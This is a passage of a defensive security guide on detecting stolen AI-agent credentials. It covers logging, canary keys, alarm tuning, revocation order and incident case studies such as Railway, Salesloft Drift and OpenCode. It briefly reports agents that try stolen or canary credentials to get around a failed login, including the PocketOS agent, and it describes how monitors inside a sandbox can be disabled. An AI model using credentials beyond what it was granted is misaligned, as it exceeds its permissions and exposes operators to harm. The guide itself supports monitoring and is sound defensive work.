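All three call for minimum permissions and some boundary around the system, and the first two also call for short-lived credentials. None specifies how many trials to run, or requires each call that must fail to be paired with one that must succeed. An organization could therefore satisfy the wording without ever testing whether its sandbox can be escaped.

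The auditor has to set the pass mark. For fixed rules, it can require every result to match the expectation written beforehand, with any mismatch keeping the agent switched off until someone explains it. For tests that involve the model, the operator first has to choose a tolerable failure rate. The 3/*n* rule then gives the smallest number of clean runs that could support that rate.

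## Detecting theft and revoking credentials

An attacker can later steal a credential even from a sandbox that passed all of these tests, by exploiting a flaw that nobody tested for. The damage then depends mostly on how quickly somebody notices the theft and revokes the credential. They may not have long. According to Google, a criminal group used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

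### What to record

The vault, the broker, the tool gateway and the outbound proxy each handle a different part of the agent's work, so the operator needs records from all four.

| Where | What to record | What it helps to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Which program fetched which credential, and when | What a thief may have |
| Broker | Method, host, path, credential used, rule applied, response code | What someone did with the credential |
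| Tool gateway | Tool, approved arguments, proposed changes, who approved them | What the agent was trying to do |
| Outbound proxy | Destination, amount of data, refusals | Where data went |

These records are much more useful if they share an identifier. The program that starts a task can create a random run number, such as `run-4821`, and store it with the names of the agent, the user and the task. Each component adds this number to its own records. Components should take the number from the session token that identifies the sandbox, not from the agent, because a compromised agent could give another run's number.

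For the shop's bug-fixing agent, a search for `run-4821` might show that the vault released the GitHub token at 14:02:10, that the broker used it a second later to open a pull request, and that the proxy sent 3 kilobytes to GitHub. The stored entry links these events to the bug fixer, the developer and bug report 42. The head of engineering can also compare the broker's records with GitHub's. If GitHub's records include a request made with the token that is missing from the broker's, somebody else has a copy of the token.

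The logs should be stored on a system where the agent's machine can add entries but not change existing ones. CISA recommends a central location outside the normal network, where an intruder can't easily reach them. The logs should also be kept for months. At one US federal agency that CISA helped, the intruders broke in about three weeks before the security software raised an alert.

### Keeping secrets out of the logs

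A log of complete requests would contain credentials from the vault, with weaker protection. Choosing which fields to record is safer than recording everything and then trying to remove the secrets. The log should omit the authorization header, cookies, request bodies, and the part of a web address after the question mark, where some services expect the key.

Investigators still need to know which credential a request used. The best label to log is the service's public identifier for the credential. If the service has none, the broker can compute a fingerprint of the secret with HMAC, using a key that the log's readers don't have. An ordinary hash is enough to protect a random 40-character token but not a password, because a thief can hash a list of common passwords and look for a match.

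Secrets also end up in records that people rarely think of as logs. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in October 2026 on Railway, the hosting company that PocketOS used. Railway's scheduling system kept a history of each customer's build, including the secrets the customer had passed to it, and the intruder read some of these histories. An auditor who has planted a dummy key in the sandbox should therefore search for it in task histories and crash reports as well as in the logs.

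### What a virtual machine hides

Companies found with Claude Cowork that the endpoint security software on a staff computer can't detect a script inside a virtual machine opening 200 files in a minute. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to raise this with customers' security teams early.

The broker and the proxy fill part of the gap because they run outside the virtual machine and handle everything that leaves it. They can't detect a script that only reads or deletes local files. A monitoring program inside the virtual machine can, but an attacker with root access can switch it off. The program should therefore send a signal every minute or so, and the operator should treat a missing signal as an alarm.

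If a company collects Cowork's event logs once an hour, an average of 30 minutes passes before anyone could notice an event, which is twice the lifetime of a 15-minute token.

### Canary credentials

The most dependable alarm is a canary credential, a fake key that no legitimate process uses. Dragos used these to catch people stealing prompts, and an operator can set up the same trap for an agent in under an hour:

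1. Create a user with no permissions in an otherwise empty AWS account, and give it an access key.
2. Put the key where a thief would look and an honest task wouldn't, such as `~/.aws/credentials` in a sandbox whose agent never uses AWS.
3. Set an alarm for any use of the key, including requests that AWS refuses. AWS usually delivers the record within about five minutes.
4. Use a different key in each place and write down which is where, so that the alarm also reveals the source of the leak.
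5. Try one key from outside to check that the alarm reaches somebody.

The vault can also hold a canary, such as an entry called `production-admin`. An alarm can go off as soon as a program fetches the entry, before anyone has used it. The broker's placeholder can also act as a canary if each sandbox gets its own. A proxy that decrypts traffic can raise an alarm when the placeholder appears in a request to any host other than the one it was made for.

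False alarms are rare but possible. Some secret scanners test the keys they find, so the operator should exclude canary keys from those scans. An agent may also try a canary key while looking for a way around a failed login. The operator should respond to this even if no attacker is involved, because the agent at PocketOS did much the same with a real token.

A canary key doesn't detect a thief who copies it but never tries it. Some thieves can also recognize a canary key without contacting AWS, because an AWS key's public identifier encodes the account number, which they can compare with the known accounts of companies that supply canaries. Creating the canary keys in one's own account avoids this.

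### Weaker signals and their false alarms

Other signals are less certain.

| Signal | Common false alarm | How to reduce false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Token used from a new address | The cloud company changed a machine's address | Send all requests through a broker with a fixed address |
| Burst of refused connections | An updated package looks for its own updates, or the agent keeps retrying | Count different destinations instead of attempts |
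| Cancelled refresh token used again | The server's reply got lost, so the program retried | Allow a few seconds' grace |
| Sudden rise in spending | A large but legitimate job | Give each agent its own key and budget |

The intruder at Railway first tried a stolen credential on various systems that rejected it. Six and a half hours after the break-in, an alert about unusual calls to the store of finished builds woke an engineer. An alert on the rejected attempts might have come sooner.

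Spending alerts work best against thieves who spend heavily. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen model keys. Its buyers can set a budget cap, so a careful buyer could stay below the alert threshold.

Even a fairly accurate alarm can be useless if theft is rare. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day and an alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of them, or about 300 times a month. If an attacker compromises one task a month and the alarm catches 90% of these, only about 0.3% of the alarms are real, and people will soon stop reading them.

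If the signals are independent, requiring two in the same task would cut false alarms to three a month and still catch 81% of the attacks. About one alarm in five would be real. In practice the signals overlap, since one package update can cause both a new address and a burst of refusals, so the improvement will be smaller. A sensible rule is to stop the agent automatically when a canary goes off and have a person review all other alarms.

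### The response, in order

1. **Stop the agent**, along with any other agents it has started and any scheduled restart. Pausing the virtual machine and saving a copy is better than deleting it, because its memory and disk hold evidence. The copy will also hold secrets, so it needs protection.
2. **Cut its network** at the host or the proxy. If only the agent's loop has stopped, a script it launched earlier may still be running.
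3. **Revoke refresh tokens and end broker sessions.** Until this is done, the thief can get a new access token whenever an old one dies.
4. **Revoke access tokens and static keys**, starting with those that can do the most damage. AWS can't cancel one set of temporary credentials from a role, but an administrator can make it refuse all those issued before a certain time. The operator should then try each old key and check that the service rejects it.
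5. **Search for copies** in transcripts, saved memory, repositories, backups and other companies' systems. The search should include anything the thief may have created, such as a new user or SSH key.
6. **Issue replacements** from a clean machine, with narrower permissions if possible.
7. **Restart the agent** from a clean image, and check its saved notes first. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in the agent's memory comes back each time the agent starts.

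Copies of an agent's credentials can be stored in systems run by other companies. Anaconda (2026) reports that an intrusion at Metabase, which supplied data analysis software to Anaconda's coding tool Kilo, exposed the Slack tokens of a small group of Kilo users. Those users had little way of knowing that an analytics company had their tokens. Kilo revoked the tokens itself.

It is also easy to overlook a credential that needs replacing. After an attack in May 2026, Grafana Labs believed it had replaced every credential involved, but later found one it had missed. Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* describes a policy of replacing anything the intruder might have reached.

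The security company Safeguard recommends creating new keys before revoking the old ones (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). This keeps programs running and is right for routine rotation. It can also be right for something like the shop's live database password, if nobody appears to be using the leaked copy. But when a thief may already be running up charges on a model key, revoking it first is better, because losing the agent for a few minutes does less harm than leaving the key active.

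### Closing the leak before changing the key

An operator can safely revoke an old key at any stage, but issuing a new one before closing the leak lets the thief get it the same way as the old one.

Suppose a skill on the shop developer's laptop prints the model provider's key in the agent's transcripts, which the attacker can read. If the head of engineering replaces the key and restarts the agent, the skill prints the new key on its next run. The shop is then worse off, because everyone believes the problem is solved.

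In the attack on Railway, an intruder escaped from a customer's build at 07:28 UTC on October 20 and took a credential that the build servers used. Railway's engineers got the alert at 13:58, fixed the flaw, and replaced the credential at 17:28. They also limited which systems the build servers could reach. The intruder then tried to escape from a build again and failed.

Up to this point the engineers had followed the right order. But they didn't know that the intruder had used the old credential to copy the code for many of Railway's own services. The intruder could search that code for other flaws, and found a second way in. Railway expelled the intruder at 09:24 the next morning, almost 26 hours after the first break-in, and cancelled every user's sessions and tokens that evening.

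In the Railway breach, the intruder obtained secrets from at most about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total, according to Cooper and colleagues. Unauthorized AI use with the stolen keys cost roughly $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. So before issuing new credentials, an operator should use the vault's and broker's logs to list everything the old ones could open, and assume that the thief has read all of it.

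### A timeline of one theft

Suppose a thief copies a refresh token, a 15-minute access token and a static API key from an agent at midnight. An alarm goes off at 00:20, and the operator immediately revokes the refresh token.

| Time | What happens | What still works for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | The thief copies all three | All three |
| 00:15 | The copied access token has expired by now, but the thief has used the refresh token to get another | Refresh token, newer access token, static key |
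| Just before 00:20 | The thief gets one more access token | Refresh token, newest access token, static key |
| 00:20 | The operator revokes the refresh token | Newest access token, static key |
| 00:35 | The newest access token expires | Static key |

The delay after 00:20 arises because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the authorization server whether the token has been revoked. If the operator revokes the refresh token at time *t* and access tokens last for *L*, the last access token expires by *t* + *L*, or 01:20 with one-hour tokens. Some services also accept tokens for a few minutes after they expire, to allow for differences between clocks.

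A service that checks for revocation on every request would reject the thief's access token at 00:20. These checks add a little delay and make the service depend on the authorization server, but they are worth having for tokens that can move money or delete data. If the thief had controlled the agent but had no copy of its tokens, ending the broker session would also have stopped the thief at 00:20.

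The static key works until somebody revokes it. If an operator revokes it at 00:30, it stops working five minutes before the last access token expires. But if the only person who can log in to the provider is away until Monday, the thief can use the key all weekend. Some keys stay valid much longer because nobody remembers them. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked key, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub tokens and publish a malicious software release.

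The operator should examine the logs up to 00:35, because 15 minutes is plenty of time to create a new user or delete a database.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift, a product of the sales software company Salesloft, puts an AI chatbot on other companies' websites. To pass conversations to a customer's sales records, it stored OAuth access and refresh tokens for that customer's accounts at Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

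According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, the thieves were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data from as early as August 8 until at least August 18. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that may have been affected.

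Salesloft said on August 20 that it had detected a security issue, 12 days after the first known data theft. Customers' logs contained earlier signs. Google published 20 network addresses that the thieves had used, and 18 of them belonged to Tor, a network that hides where its users are. One of the thieves' programs connected to Salesforce under the name `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`. An alert for any use of Drift's tokens from a new address would probably have gone off on the first day. The thieves deleted the records of their queries, but the event logs survived.

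Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20. They could do this centrally because the tokens belonged to one registered application. The notice to customers asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025), so it gave them no reason to look for a break-in.

The thieves were mainly after other credentials, which people had typed into support cases and similar records. They searched the stolen data for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for the data company Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's tokens left these credentials working, so each customer had to find and revoke its own.

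The first revocation also missed some of Drift's other connections. Thieves had used Drift's email tokens on August 9 to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on August 28, revoked those tokens, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Cloudflare, one of the victims, disconnected all outside services from its Salesforce account, issued new secrets, and began replacing them every week.

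Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference here, because the thieves had the refresh tokens too. The same kind of theft happened in June 2026 at Klue, a market research platform. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the victims included several security companies.

### OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode is a popular open-source coding agent. Console, its optional hosted service for teams, is a third-party credential broker for models. A team saves its OpenAI, Anthropic or Google key in Console, which calls the provider for members so that they never see the key.

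On the night of October 16, 2026, an intruder reached an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the intruder may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of Console users. OpenCode hasn't said how many people that is, when the access began, or whether the intruder copied any keys. Keys saved only in the OpenCode program on users' own computers were not involved.

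OpenCode emailed the affected users on the morning of October 17. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026) reports that some of them already knew something was wrong because OpenAI and Anthropic had sent them usage alerts. Users have reported losses of about €200 to $1,700. These are individual claims, and a key could have leaked some other way, but several similar reports on the same weekend are probably not a coincidence.

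A model provider may notice misuse first because it can compare current traffic with the key's usual pattern. Trend Micro cites one customer's account that OpenAI warned a customer of the hosting company Vercel about a leaked key on April 10, 2026, nine days before Vercel announced its breach. An unexpected alert from a provider is therefore worth investigating even if no supplier has reported a problem.

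OpenCode told users to revoke their keys at each provider. A key deleted from Console still works, because Console only has a copy. A spending limit in Console doesn't help either, because the thief's requests go straight to the provider. 凤凰网's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Lydia Hallie as saying that the company had itself cancelled all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked. This protects people who missed the email, but it also stops their programs without notice.

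Salesloft could get thousands of tokens cancelled together, but OpenCode had to rely on its users and the providers to cancel keys, because each key belonged to a user's own account. Operators who give a supplier a static key should therefore expect to revoke it themselves, perhaps at night. The inventory should list where to revoke each key at the service that issued it, and at least two people should be able to log in there.
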